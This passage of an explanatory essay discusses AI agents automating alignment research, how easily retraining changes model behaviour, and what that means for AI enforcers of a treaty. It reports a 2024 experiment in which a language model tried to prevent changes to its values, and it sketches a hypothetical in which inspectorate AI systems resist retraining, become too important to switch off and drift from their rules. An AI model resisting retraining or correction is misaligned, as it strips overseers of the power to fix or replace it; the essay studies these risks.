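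For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour and checked the model's score. The agents shared their results and tried again. The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Methods discovered by the agents also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

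Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had only one attempt each, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores.

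In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and only around 2,400 examples, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

Easy retraining could help preserve a settlement, because an institution could quickly correct an enforcer that had started to drift. But it could also make the settlement fragile. If a few thousand examples can greatly change a system's behaviour within days, whoever controls the enforcer's training may effectively control the treaty. Chen and colleagues trained models only towards safer behaviour, so their study doesn't establish that training in the opposite direction would be as easy.

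They also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on other tasks. An enforcer would probably need this kind of training every time the signatories upgraded it to keep up with newer weapons. A system that passed every test when the treaty was signed might lose the relevant values in its first upgrade.

The study covers only failures that researchers can already measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to check, so AI systems doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect. Developers would then be confident that a system was aligned when it wasn't. For a permanent institution this could be worse than an obvious failure, because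 the founders would give up their power to intervene, believing wrongly that the system was aligned.

Some evidence also suggests that trained values can resist change. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which a language model sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being instructed to. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that training a model to behave more consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has. Neither result shows that a model's values could survive a determined effort to replace them, let alone centuries of upgrades.

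If AI systems did keep their values, institutions could more easily become permanent, even if nobody intended it. Suppose the treaty's signatories use AI systems to run the inspectorate simply for convenience. Thirty years later every government wants to change the rules, but the systems resist retraining and have become too important to switch off. The treaty would then be close to permanent.

A system that resists retraining may still apply its rules inconsistently, because the records and messages it works with can cause its goals to drift even if its training never changes. The same enforcer could therefore depart from the treaty in its daily work and resist the retraining meant to correct it.
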